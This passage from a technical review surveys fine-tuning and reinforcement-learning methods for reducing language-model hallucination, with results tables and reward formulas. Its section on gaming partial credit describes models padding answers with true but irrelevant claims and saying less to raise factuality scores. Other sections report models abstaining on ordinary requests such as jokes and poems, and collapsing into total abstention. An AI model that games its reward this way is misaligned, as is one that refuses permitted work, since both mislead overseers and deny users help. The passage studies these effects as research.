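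| Training of the 1.5-billion-parameter model | New facts learned | Held-out known facts still right |
|---|---|---|
| All weights | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Feed-forward weights only | 94.1% | 78.2% |
| Attention weights only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| All weights, with self-distillation | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| All weights, known facts only | – | 95.8% |

Training only the attention weights protects the old facts because the model hardly learns any new ones. It still learns the task, with 94.6% accuracy on the known facts in its training set. This protection does not seem to be specific to attention. Training only a portion of the feed-forward weights taught the model 24% of the new facts and preserved 88% of the held-out ones, so the loss depends mainly on how much new material the model learns. (One appendix states that training all the attention weights is not enough to prevent forgetting, but this is inconsistent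 with the paper's figures.) Freezing weights is therefore useful for changing a model's format or tone, but not for adding facts.

Self-distillation is meant for developers who want to do both. It has three steps:

1. Train the model on the known facts for one pass, so that it learns the question format.
2. Save a frozen copy, called the teacher.
3. Continue training on all 16,000 facts, with a penalty for moving away from the teacher's probabilities.

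For each token, the loss is

−log p(correct token) + λ τ² KL(teacher ‖ student)

The first term is the ordinary SFT loss. The KL divergence in the second term sums t × log(t ÷ s) over all possible tokens, where t is the teacher's probability for a token and s is the current model's. It is zero when the two models agree. The weight λ sets the strength of the penalty. The temperature τ divides both models' raw scores before they become probabilities, so a low τ puts more emphasis on the most likely tokens. Kaplan and colleagues used λ = 1 and τ = 0.5.

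The effect is easiest to see with τ = 1, where the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities are halfway between the teacher's and the training answer's. If a training example places an unfamiliar town in Greece, and the teacher gave Greece 10% and Italy 30%, ordinary SFT pushes the model's probability for Greece towards 100%. With the penalty, the targets are 55% for Greece and 15% for Italy. At those targets, the model answers correctly, but its probabilities have changed less than under ordinary SFT, and it keeps the teacher's ranking of the other countries.

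With self-distillation, accuracy on the held-out facts ended about 2 points below its peak instead of 15, and the model learned almost as many new facts. Penalties and limits on changes to the weights helped much less, and the best of them left held-out accuracy at 83.4%. The benefit of self-distillation seems to come from the teacher's ranking of likely answers. In a related test, a penalty on only the teacher's 76 most probable tokens worked about as well as one on the whole vocabulary, while a penalty on 76 random tokens had no effect.

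Because real training data rarely consists of neat question-and-answer facts, Kaplan and colleagues also trained the small Qwen model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a general set of instructions and replies. Final accuracy on known facts was 7.4 points below the highest accuracy in any of the runs with ordinary SFT, 1.7 points below it with self-distillation and 0.9 points below it with attention-only training. Another language model judged the replies better than reference replies in 50.5% of cases with ordinary SFT, 52.3% with self-distillation and 47.2% with attention-only training, up from about 39% for the base model.

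These differences were measured on 229 facts, so 7.4 points is about 17 facts. Ordinary SFT reached the highest accuracy, 86.9%, after its third pass, and ended only 2.6 points below the base model. Early stopping would have kept the facts in this case too, but the developer would have had to know when to stop. Reply quality was best after the fourth pass, when accuracy on known facts had already dropped to 80.3%.

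### Why new facts damage old ones

Kaplan and colleagues compare three explanations for why fine-tuning can add factual errors. The model may learn to always answer, since every training example has an answer. It may have limited capacity, so that new facts displace old ones. Or interference may occur, where an update for one fact also changes the model's answers about similar things.

To separate them, the researchers taught the model made-up facts about which country a place is in. Some places had name-like identifiers assembled from pieces of real names, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned both kinds completely. Accuracy on real places fell by 39 points with a million name-like places, but by no more than 4 points with any number of random identifiers. With 10,000 facts, accuracy fell by 10.3 points for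 name-like identifiers, 7.2 when random pieces replaced one part of each name, 3.8 when they replaced two parts, and 2.1 for fully random identifiers.

A simple model of memory explains why similarity would matter. If the network stores each fact as a link between an internal representation of the subject and an answer, then one training step on a new fact changes the scores for an old subject by

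learning rate × effect on the answer × overlap between the two subjects

Teaching the model that Bergadena is in Greece also raises the score of Greece for Milan, because the representations of the two names overlap. The model gets Milan's country wrong once Greece scores higher than Italy. This explanation also fits the larger losses among facts that the model was less confident about, since a wrong answer needs a smaller increase in score to pass the correct one.

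The experiment is strong evidence against limited capacity, because the model learned a million random-identifier facts with little forgetting. It is weaker evidence against copied behaviour. The test used only questions the model could answer before fine-tuning, so it would not have detected a new tendency to guess about unfamiliar subjects. The model could also have learned to guess about anything that looks like a place name, in which case training on random identifiers would do no harm. Copied behaviour also explains the damage that Gekhman and colleagues found on unrelated kinds of questions more easily than overlap between similar names does. *Don't Make It Up* reports that ordinary fine-tuning also weakens a model's ability to express uncertainty, which a test of retained facts does not measure. Interference probably explains much of why models lose facts, but SFT may separately teach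 them to answer when they should abstain.

### Training on terms that do not exist

If SFT can teach a model to answer regardless of what it knows, it might also teach a model to say when it doesn't know. One method is to replace the answers to unknown questions with "I don't know", but the model may only memorise which questions to decline. In *HypoTermInstruct*, Uluoglakci and Taskaya Temizel try to avoid this with questions that pair a real term with an invented one, such as "Nano-Sync Fusion Technology". The desired answer explains the real term and says that the other is unfamiliar. The researchers searched for the invented terms with three search engines and in a large text corpus, to make it unlikely that any model had seen them.

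The first version of the study had 400 training runs on two instruction-tuned models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 4B. The full paper, *Inducing Epistemological Humility in Large Language Models* (2026), added their base versions, bringing the total to 800 runs in 400 pairs. Both runs in a pair used the same settings and number of examples (about 69,000), but in one run the new data replaced 13% of the ordinary instruction data. The table gives the median change in points. FActScore here measures the accuracy of longer texts, and MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

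| Model | Invented-term test | FActScore | MMLU | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | +0.19 | +0.39 | −0.26 | −1.87 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | +1.15 | +0.86 | −0.26 | −0.58 |
| Gemma 3 4B, base | +24.95 | +0.69 | −0.35 | −2.29 |
| Gemma 3 4B, instruction-tuned | +25.91 | +0.61 | −0.31 | −0.46 |

The drawbacks are small. The MMLU loss is statistically significant for two of the four models, and the safety loss is significant only for the base versions, which had no earlier safety training. The models said they did not know a real term 0.1 to 1.8 points more often, but they ignored real terms less often, so the share of useful answers about real terms rose.

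The benefits are uneven, though. Gemma improved by about 25 points on questions like those in its training data, while Llama barely changed. On texts about real subjects, neither gained a full point. Uluoglakci and Taskaya Temizel argue that the models learned a general ability to recognise the limits of their knowledge. In their example, a biography of the singer Liam Payne, the control model invented an acting career for him, while the other model stopped after wrongly calling him an actor. The FActScore results suggest that this transfer is real but weak. It is also easier for a model to recognise that it knows nothing about a made-up technology than that it knows too little about a real person.

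### Fitting the training answers to the model

A developer can also leave the questions unchanged and edit the answers to contain only what the model already knows. *Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler and colleagues, 2026) calls this knowledge-aligned SFT and compares several versions of it on the base model Qwen3-4B, using 3,468 prompts with answers written by volunteers.

Their first method, Evidence Rewrite, starts from the base model's own answer. A second model splits the answer into claims, checks them against Wikipedia and writes a new answer from the supported ones. Their second method, Recall Rewrite, starts from the volunteer's answer and needs no outside evidence:

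1. GPT-5-mini splits the answer into claims and writes five questions about each factual one.
2. The base model answers every question twice.
3. A claim counts as known if at least two of its questions get an answer that supports it and no more than two get an answer that contradicts it.
4. GPT-5-mini rewrites the answer without the unknown claims, or replaces it with an abstention if too little remains.

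The procedure cost $44 and removed about 21% of the factual claims, some of them true. For example, one volunteer had written that dark matter makes up about 85% of the matter in the universe. The base model answered 27% all ten times, so the procedure removed the 85% figure.

Becker and colleagues then asked each trained model for 500 biographies and for descriptions of 500 other subjects, such as the Brandenburg Gate. The percentages below are shares of the claims that the checker could confirm or refute, in replies where the model did not abstain.

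| Training answers | Biographies: abstentions | Biographies: supported claims | Biographies: share supported | Other subjects: share supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteers' originals | 4 | 5,061 | 36.0% | 76.6% |
| Base model's own, unchecked | 6 | 5,066 | 34.0% | 73.0% |
| Originals without low-probability claims | 3 | 5,043 | 45.1% | 81.2% |
| Evidence Rewrite | 6 | 3,663 | 42.3% | 80.1% |
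| Recall Rewrite | 252 | 2,561 | 56.2% | 84.2% |

Recall Rewrite has the highest accuracy but gives about half as much correct information about people. Its FActScore on biographies is 76.4, against 34.1 for the original answers, but Becker and colleagues count every abstention as a fully supported reply, and the model abstained on half the biographies. In a fairer comparison, limited to the 248 people both models wrote about, the average biography went from 14.7 true and 15.6 false claims to 10.3 true and 8.0 false. The share of true claims rose only from 49% to 56%, so most of the FActScore improvement comes from abstaining.

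The Recall Rewrite model was mostly right to abstain. It declined to write biographies of 252 people. The model trained on the original answers wrote biographies for 248 of them, and in 224 of those, fewer than 40% of the claims were true. For example, it described Maja Jager, a Danish archer, as a Swedish singer. But the Recall Rewrite model also declined to describe the blood thinner Lovenox, about which the other model made 21 claims, all correct.

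In another experiment relevant to copied behaviour, Becker and colleagues kept the prompts and the 302 abstentions in the training set the same and varied only whether the factual claims in the other answers were known to the model. With only known claims, the model abstained on 214 of the 500 biographies. With half of them unknown it abstained on 13, and with only unknown claims on 4. The same abstentions were far less effective when the other training answers stated things the model did not know. The experiment used one model, and the answers with only unknown claims were also shorter, but it is the best evidence here that unknown facts in SFT encourage guessing as well as forgetting.

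Recall Rewrite had little effect on general ability, averaging 68.9 on four tests of coding, mathematics, instruction following and common misconceptions, compared with 69.8 for ordinary SFT. But the model abstained on 30 of 541 instruction-following prompts, mostly requests for things like jokes and poems, which need no particular knowledge. The model probably learned this from its training data, in which GPT-5-mini had sometimes replaced good answers with abstentions. It did this to the answer to a logic puzzle about pizza, even though it had removed no claims from that answer. Forbidding abstentions in such cases would be an easy fix.

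Other methods keep the training answers and change the loss. *PRISM* (Xu, Zheng and Song, 2026) changes what the model learns only at the tokens that commit it to a fact. *Alleviating Hallucinations from Knowledge Misalignment in Large Language Models* (Huang, Feng and colleagues) builds an option to abstain into the objective.

Becker and colleagues also applied Recall Rewrite to a second base model, OLMo 3 7B, whose developers have published versions from each stage of post-training. On biographies, 47.3% of the Recall Rewrite model's claims were supported, compared with 30.7% for the developers' SFT version and 51.8% for their final version after preference optimisation and reinforcement learning. On the other subjects, the Recall Rewrite model did better than all of the developers' versions. Nobody has yet tested whether combining Recall Rewrite with the later training stages would produce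 larger gains than either does alone.

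## Training on rewards for checked facts

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate finished answers, and someone has to make sure the answers contain only facts the model has already learned. Later stages of post-training can start from the model's own answers instead. The model generates several answers to a question, an automatic checker compares them with documents, and training makes the more accurate ones more likely. Developers can do this with a fixed set of preference pairs or with rewards computed during training.

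### Preference pairs ranked by accuracy

In *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) built preference pairs without human labels. They sampled several answers to each prompt and scored the claims in each answer, either by comparing them with reference texts or by measuring the model's confidence in them. In each pair, the answer with the higher average score became the preferred one for direct preference optimisation (DPO). *FLAME* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar procedure in which a model wrote ten biographies of each person and any two with different FActScores formed a pair, giving up to 45 pairs per person.

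A preferred answer only has to be more accurate than the other one. If it has six true claims and four false ones, training can make the false claims more probable too. *Mask-DPO* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) therefore trains only on the correct sentences of the preferred answer and the incorrect sentences of the other answer. Researchers also usually collect the pairs of answers only once, before training, so training on these pairs cannot correct errors that appear later.

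The gains looked small in later comparisons. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) retrained FLAME's models at their original size of 70 billion parameters. Ordinary preference training lowered the FActScore on biographies from 53.9 to 51.6, while FLAME's version went from 54.6 to 54.2, so the factual pairs mostly prevented a loss. A judge preferred FLAME's answers to the ordinary model's for helpfulness in 37.7% of cases, compared with 51.2% in the original paper. The retraining used substitutes for FLAME's unreleased reward models, which may explain part of that gap.

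### How an all-or-nothing reward works

Reinforcement learning (RL) replaces the fixed pairs with new answers at every step. Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, propose a reward for this called Binary Retrieval-Augmented Reward, or Binary RAR:

1. Before training, the researchers select real user prompts that call for facts, run a Google search for each and save up to ten web pages.
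2. The model writes eight answers to a prompt.
3. For each answer, a search picks the eight most relevant passages from the saved pages.
4. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, reads the prompt, the answer and the passages and looks for contradictions. The reward is 1 if it finds none and 0 if it finds any.
5. The GRPO algorithm compares the eight rewards and updates the model, which then answers the next prompts.

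Reading the whole answer at once makes training two to four times as fast as checking it claim by claim.

Chen, Asai and colleagues describe the reward as 1 only for answers that are entirely correct, but they instruct the checker to count a claim as correct if the passages do not mention it. An invented middle name therefore passes if no passage gives the real one. This looser rule has an advantage, because a checker that requires support also rejects true claims. Amatya and colleagues had two people label 300 claims that VeriScore had judged. Where the two agreed, VeriScore was right on 97% of the claims it had accepted but only 65% of those it had rejected. Rewarding supported claims therefore also discourages some true but obscure ones.

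Training maximises

expected reward − β × KL(trained model ‖ original model)

The KL term penalizes drifting from the original model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. In theory, the best solution multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(reward ÷ β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. Chen, Asai and colleagues used a β of 0.001 for their larger model, so an answer that passes the check gains a factor of e^1000 over one that fails. Answers that pass keep their probabilities relative to each other, so the best solution is the original model with its failing answers removed. Real training stops well before that point.

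With a partial-credit reward, however, if one answer scores 0.9 and another 0.8, the same formula multiplies the odds favouring the first by e^100. Training then favours whatever scores highest, however unnatural it is, and small quirks of the scoring method matter much more.

### Results on Qwen3

Chen, Asai and colleagues trained two open reasoning models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B, and used four tests of hallucination. Biography and WildHallucination require long answers, and their hallucination rate is the share of claims that are unsupported. WildHallucination asks about rarer people, places and other subjects. PopQA and GPQA require short answers but allow the model to abstain, and their hallucination rate is the share of all questions it answers wrongly. PopQA covers both more and less popular subjects, while GPQA is a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science.

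They compared Binary RAR with four alternatives. SFT trained on the most accurate of eight sampled answers, and DPO trained on the two answers of similar length that differed most in accuracy. Of the two other RL runs, one used a VeriScore reward, based on the share of supported claims, and the other used a language model's rating of general quality from 0 to 10. AlpacaEval, in the table below, measures how often a judge prefers the model's replies to reference replies. It is one of ten capability tests, which also cover instruction following, factual knowledge, reasoning and coding.

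| Qwen3-8B | Biography | WildHallucination | PopQA | GPQA | AlpacaEval | Ten capability tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.2% | 47.6% | 71.2% | 50.0% | 54.7 | 61.6 |
| SFT | 75.3% | 46.5% | 70.4% | 50.0% | 55.7 | 61.2 |
| DPO | 66.9% | 39.8% | 65.2% | 49.1% | 53.0 | 61.2 |
| RL, quality judge | 80.4% | 50.3% | 68.8% | 48.0% | 55.0 | 60.6 |
| RL, VeriScore | 51.7% | 29.5% | 43.6% | 41.1% | 42.2 | 59.6 |
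| RL, Binary RAR | 45.8% | 29.2% | 26.8% | 28.3% | 53.9 | 62.2 |

On long answers, the average over both tests fell from 61.9% to 37.5%. The paper's introduction gives a fall from 76.2% to 45.8%, which is for Biography alone. On short answers, the average fell from 60.6% to 27.6%. The abstract's "44.4% and 21.7% fewer incorrect answers" on PopQA and GPQA are percentage points. The relative reductions are 62% and 43%.

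Using the quality judge made long answers less accurate. In one example, correcting a factual error raised the judge's rating by only 0.1, because the rating depended mostly on thorough coverage.

Binary RAR also preserved general ability best. Its AlpacaEval score fell by 1.4% in relative terms, compared with 22.8% for the VeriScore reward. Reasoning and coding scores changed little under any method, probably because the training data had little to do with them. But the researchers stopped a run when any capability score fell by more than 10%, so they used these tests to control training as well as evaluate it. They also stopped the VeriScore run after 1,000 steps and usually ran the others for 2,000. The contrast on AlpacaEval was weaker with the smaller Qwen3-4B, whose score rose from 41.7 to 43.0 with Binary RAR and fell to 38.4 with VeriScore.

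### How models game partial credit

A model rewarded for the share of its claims that are correct can score well without becoming more useful. It can say less, make vague statements that are trivially true, or add true statements that nobody asked for. *Baichuan-M3* (2026), a report on a medical model, calls the last method dilution. An answer with four errors in 20 claims has a hallucination rate of 20%, and adding 20 true but useless claims cuts the rate to 10% without correcting any errors.

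In *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025), researchers at Meta asked a model in training who Leon Wildes was. It replied that he was an immigration attorney, said that details about his work were not readily available, and then gave many correct facts about immigration law.

Their solution was a reward with three parts:

F ÷ (T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μ × (1 if a judge prefers the answer to the original model's, otherwise 0)

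T is the number of claims and F is the number that VeriScore marks as supported. The first part rewards accuracy, the second detail, and the third relevance. Running VeriScore's steps in parallel cut the time per answer from two minutes to under five seconds, which made it fast enough for training. The researchers then trained Llama 3.1 8B to reason before answering, first with SFT and then with RL. The table gives averages over six tests of long answers. The win rate is the share of cases in which GPT-4o rated the trained model's answer above the original model's.

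| Training of Llama 3.1 8B | Share supported | Supported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 45.0% | 23.5 | – |
| SFT | 55.9% | 17.5 | 51.0% |
| SFT, then DPO | 67.8% | 25.7 | 37.8% |
| RL: accuracy only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| RL: accuracy and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| RL: accuracy and relevance (μ = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| RL: all three (λ = 0.01) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
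| RL: all three (λ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

The run with the highest accuracy has the lowest win rate, because the model filled its answers with true general statements. The relevance term prevents most of this. The paper's main model was trained with λ set to 0, so it had no separate reward for detail. It still gives 23% more supported claims than the original. One reason may be the 1 in the denominator, which slightly favours longer answers. An answer with 7 supported claims out of 10 earns 0.64, and one with 28 out of 40 earns 0.68.

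These results complicate two conclusions from the Qwen3 experiments. DPO came within 0.3 points of RL on accuracy, so training on fixed pairs doesn't always give small gains, though here it lowered quality much more than RL did. The VeriScore reward that Binary RAR outperformed seems to have included only the accuracy term. Adding a relevance term to that partial-credit reward might have preserved more of the AlpacaEval score.

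Amatya and colleagues tried to reproduce Meta's result with about a tenth of the training steps, updating only a small set of added weights. Accuracy rose by 1.1 points on biographies and 2.8 on a set of general factual instructions, while the number of supported claims fell slightly on both. These results are weak evidence about the full method. The team also found true but irrelevant claims in 36% of the trained model's biographies, which they interpret as a sign of gaming. But the figure was up to 46% for the other methods that produced long answers, so Meta's reward may not have caused the irrelevant claims.

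General ability did appear to decline in the reproduction. Accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell from 41.6% to 23.1%. Nearly all of that drop occurred by the end of the SFT stage, before any factuality reward was used.

### Does all-or-nothing scoring prevent gaming?

Chen, Asai and colleagues argue that their reward resists gaming because it gives no partial credit. Padding indeed doesn't help, since an answer with any detected error scores 0 however many true sentences the model adds. But the incentive to say less becomes stronger, and "I don't know" always passes. If each claim has an independent 90% chance of passing the check, an answer with five claims earns the reward 59% of the time, and one with 30 claims only 4% of the time. If the reward were the share of correct claims, the expected reward would be 0.9 for both.

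In the paper's experiments, lowering the drift penalty β from 0.003 to 0.001 led a model to give very short, uninformative answers, and its AlpacaEval win rate fell. Turning VeriScore into a yes-or-no reward with a cut-off at 50% still reduced quality. Having the Binary RAR checker rate answers from 0 to 10 also reduced quality, because the model learned which styles the checker rated highly. Binary scoring is therefore not enough by itself. The method also depends on judging the answer as a whole and on a strong enough drift penalty.

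In *From Refuse to Richness* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a similar reward did more damage. The reward was 1 if every factual sentence in an answer had support and 0 otherwise. The researchers listed key points for each question and measured how many the answers covered. For creative writing, a judge compared the model's texts with those of a fixed reference model.

| Reward for Qwen3-4B | Fully supported answers | Coverage of key points | Claims per answer | Creative-writing wins |
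|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 21.4% | 45.9% | 16.0 | 20.8% |
| All-or-nothing support | 41.2% | 33.4% | 11.7 | 10.8% |
| Key points only | 9.7% | 54.6% | 36.0 | 37.6% |
| Support, key points and relevance | 27.3% | 49.9% | 24.9 | 29.2% |

The all-or-nothing reward nearly doubled the share of fully supported answers, but the answers covered less of what the question required, and the model won half as many creative-writing comparisons. For a second model, a version of Llama trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, coverage fell from 36.4% to 16.3%. In early runs, that model's answers shrank so quickly that the researchers added a penalty for very short ones.

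The details of the reward seem to matter, since Binary RAR preserved AlpacaEval scores on the same Qwen3-4B. One likely reason for the difference is that Wang and colleagues also failed answers for unsupported claims, not just contradicted ones, which makes every extra claim riskier. Their combined reward puts half its weight on support, 40% on key points and 10% on relevance. It improved all four measures over the original model, but lost most of the gain in fully supported answers.

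An all-or-nothing reward can also fail to improve the model, because GRPO gets no signal from a group of answers that all score 0. According to *SEVA* (2026), this happens whenever a model cannot reliably get every required part of an answer right. A small model, for example, will rarely write a long biography without errors. Binary RAR probably avoids some of this problem because it gives a 0 only to answers with a detected contradiction.

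*Only Say What You Know* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of reward by training five models on questions from a Reddit forum and scoring them with VeriScore's combination of accuracy and detail. Neither reward had a consistent advantage. Qwen3-8B went from 65.6 to 65.8 with Binary RAR and to 65.2 with Meta's kind of reward, Llama 3.1 8B rose from 61.5 to about 68 with either, and Qwen3-4B fell slightly with both. The combined score gives little credit for accuracy gained by saying less, so it may hide a large fall in errors. Luo and colleagues did better with SFT on examples in which the model marks each step of its reasoning as reliable or unreliable and answers only from the reliable ones, which raised Llama to 71.8.

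### Rewards that protect content

Several later methods reward content separately from accuracy. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) checks answers against a list of facts prepared in advance, and adds a general quality reward and a length penalty. *Mitigating Hallucination in Financial Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Fine-Grained Knowledge Verification* (2026) averages two rewards. The first shrinks with each wrong fact, up to a limit, and the second is 1 only if the answer contains at least as many facts as the original model's. The second reward prevents the model from scoring well by saying less, though the model could still replace useful facts with trivial ones.

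Each term added to the reward can have side effects. In *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026), a customer-support model rewarded for both accuracy and coverage nearly stopped looking things up in the company's knowledge base. The researchers added a small bonus for retrieving the relevant sections, scaled by the answer's accuracy. The model then retrieved more and hallucinated slightly less. When they doubled the bonus, the hallucination rate rose to 30.7%.

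### Knowledge or selectivity

Binary RAR seems to lower the hallucination rate by getting the model to leave out more of its guesses, rather than by helping it recall more facts. Qwen3-8B's biographies went from an average of 30.0 claims to 13.6, losing about 16 unsupported claims each, while the number of correct claims hardly changed, from 8.8 to 8.6.

Forced-answer accuracy supports the same conclusion. When the model had to answer, it got 20.6% right on PopQA, compared with 20.2% before training, and 48.8% on GPQA, compared with 48.2%, so it had neither gained nor lost much knowledge. When it could abstain, it did so on 55.2% of PopQA questions. The paper's figures imply that right answers fell from about 20% of all questions to 18%, while wrong answers fell from 71.2% to 26.8%. Abstaining at random on that many questions would have removed about half of the right answers. On GPQA the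 model was worse at choosing which questions to skip, and right answers fell from about 49% to 44%.

The reward encourages this because an abstention earns 1, the same as a correct answer, so when the model is unsure, the reward does not favor recalling the right answer over abstaining. The change is still a large improvement for users, because the claims the model no longer makes were mostly false.

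Accuracy on attempted questions alone does not show whether a model is still useful. Amatya and colleagues tested the published model from another method, KnowRL, on 500 SimpleQA questions. Its accuracy on attempted questions was 5.7%, up from 2.0% for the starting model. But it declined 93% of the questions and answered only two correctly, down from nine.

The results for Meta's model are harder to interpret because it gave more supported claims than the original, which selectivity alone cannot explain. The extra claims may come from better recall, from reasoning before answering, or from general statements that are easy to get right. The paper reports no forced-answer test that would distinguish between these explanations.

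RL can improve recall. In *Beyond Reasoning* (2026), it raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, from 30.2% to 46.4%, while SFT and DPO left it almost unchanged. On PopQA, RL raised accuracy from 23.5% to 31.4%. The model apparently had many of these facts stored but could not reliably retrieve them. RL did not help on the more obscure questions of SimpleQA, where accuracy went from 5.4% to 4.7%.

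## Training models to say they do not know

Binary RAR led models to abstain because its reward counts "I don't know" as a success. The usual reward for training models to reason discourages abstaining because, like most benchmarks, it gives points only for right answers.

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, measured the damage with maths problems that cannot be answered. They had OpenAI's o3-mini rewrite some of about 40,000 competition problems, for example by deleting a condition. In one original problem, someone writes down consecutive whole numbers starting with 1 and erases one, and the solver has to find the erased number from the average of the rest. When the rewrite leaves out the starting number, four different answers fit (7, 21, 37 and 40). A model trained with ordinary RL assumed there were 18 numbers and answered 37.

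Reinforcement learning (RL) with right-or-wrong rewards made models abstain less often on unanswerable questions, even though every prompt told them to reply "I don't know" if they did not know. This happened in all four models tested, which had 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. On a set of unanswerable problems written by people, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct abstained 30% of the time before RL and 8% after. The other three models abstained 0% or 1% of the time after RL.

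The researchers then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones and rewarded the model for abstaining on them. After this training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct abstained on 85% of the human-written problems and on 99% of unanswerable factual questions, such as where all aliens are located. Its accuracy fell from 90% to 85% on school maths problems and from 57% to 50% on problems from a 2023 competition. The smallest model hardly changed its behaviour until unanswerable problems made up 30% of its training data.

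The 99% is hard to interpret because Shi and colleagues did not test answerable factual questions. A model that declined every factual question would score 100%. Their training also gives no reward for abstaining on a solvable problem that the model cannot solve, so it teaches the model to detect defective questions more than to detect when it does not know the answer.

### Three-valued rewards

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer, the same values as in AA-Omniscience's net score. Answering therefore has a higher expected reward than abstaining when confidence is above 50%. The models were trained on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and tested on CRAG and three other sets, with and without retrieved documents. The figures below are average shares of all questions.

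| Llama 3.1 8B | With documents: right | With documents: wrong | Without: right | Without: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 37.7% | 54.1% | 32.1% | 53.1% |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 52.2% | 47.7% | 36.7% | 63.3% |
| Three-valued reward | 44.4% | 18.8% | 31.0% | 20.5% |

Training with the three-valued reward removes most of the original model's errors with almost no loss of right answers. The comparison with right-or-wrong training is more informative because both models had reinforcement learning. In that comparison, the model trained with the three-valued reward scores 6 to 8 points lower on right answers.

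On CRAG with documents, raising the abstention reward from −0.5 to 0 reduced wrong answers by 7.5 points and right answers by 1.1 points. Raising it to 0.5 reduced wrong answers by only a further 3.6 points and right answers by a further 6.1. That second increase makes sense only if a wrong answer does at least 1.7 times as much harm as a right answer does good. Wei and colleagues call 0 the best setting, but their score assumes that a wrong answer does exactly as much harm as a right answer does good.

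The same setting can also affect models very differently. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on four-option questions from medical entrance exams, adding "I don't know" as a fifth option. A right answer scored 1 and a wrong one −1. Each cell in the table gives the percentages of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions.

| Abstention reward | Answering pays above | Granite 3.3 2B | Qwen3 4B |
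|---|---|---|---|
| No RL | – | 45 / 49 / 7 | 65 / 27 / 7 |
| −0.5 | 25% | 49 / 51 / 0 | 61 / 39 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46 / 46 / 7 | 60 / 33 / 7 |
| 0 | 50% | 15 / 6 / 78 | 56 / 27 / 16 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48 / 10 / 41 |

When the reward for abstaining is −0.5, abstaining never scores better on average than guessing, because a blind guess among four options is right 25% of the time. At a reward of 0.3, Granite abstained on every question. Qwen did better, but at a reward of 0 its share of right answers was 10 percentage points lower than before training, and it made no fewer errors. The tests had only about 100 questions, so small differences could be due to chance, but Granite's jump from 7% to 78% is far too large to be chance.

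RL can only reinforce abstentions that the model produces. Granite almost never abstained on open-ended maths problems, and RL with a reward of −0.25 didn't change that, though it raised the share of right answers from 46% to 66%. Jha and colleagues then tried SFT before RL, replacing a random 30% of the answers with "I don't know". After RL, this model abstained on 39% of the problems and got only 26% wrong, but it got only 35% right.

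### The abstention trap

Granite's collapse has a likely explanation in how GRPO compares each answer with the others in its group. The training signal for an answer, called its advantage, is

advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

Suppose a model responds to a question eight times, giving six wrong answers with a reward of −1 each and two abstentions with a reward of 0. The mean reward is −0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Subtracting the mean from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives each abstention an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong answer an advantage of −0.58, so training favours abstaining.

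Now suppose the developer wants to discourage abstention and sets its reward to −0.9, barely better than a mistake. The mean becomes −0.975 and the standard deviation shrinks to 0.043. Each abstention is only 0.075 above the mean, but dividing by the smaller standard deviation gives +1.73 again. In a group with only wrong answers and abstentions, the advantage of an abstention is always

√(number of wrong answers ÷ number of abstentions)

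as long as abstaining earns more than being wrong. The size of the reward cancels out. It matters only if the group also contains a right answer. If one of the six wrong answers had been right, each abstention would get +0.71 with a reward of 0 and −0.27 with a reward of −0.9.

In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) call the result the abstention trap. They found that groups with only wrong answers and abstentions dominate the groups that affect abstention early in training. These groups push the model to abstain before it has found the right answers it could sometimes produce. Once all eight samples in a group are abstentions, their rewards are equal and the training signal disappears. In their smallest-batch run with the three-valued reward, Llama 3.1 8B quickly reached 100% abstention and stayed there.

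### Making the reward depend on the question

KARL changes the reward according to what the group contains. If at least one sample is right, right answers earn 1 and both wrong answers and abstentions earn −1. If none is right, abstentions earn 1 and wrong answers −1. This rule alone would still push towards abstention early on, so training has two stages:

1. Half of the questions use a right-or-wrong reward, under which groups without a right answer give no signal. The other half use KARL's rule, which keeps some abstentions alive.
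2. All questions use KARL's rule, which turns many of the remaining errors into abstentions.

Gao and colleagues trained on Natural Questions and compared the results on held-out questions from the same set.

| Llama 3.1 8B | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 38.7% | 55.3% | 6.0% |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 56.3% | 43.7% | 0.0% |
| Three-valued reward | 34.9% | 11.5% | 53.6% |
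| KARL, first stage only | 50.6% | 31.4% | 18.0% |
| KARL, both stages | 42.7% | 16.7% | 40.6% |

The paper's "38.6%" reduction in hallucinations is a drop of 38.6 percentage points, from 55.3% to 16.7% of all questions. KARL gives more right answers and fewer wrong ones than the original model, but its share of right answers is 13.6 points lower than with right-or-wrong training. It also makes more errors than the three-valued reward, and is better than that reward only if an error does less than 1.5 times as much harm as a right answer does good.

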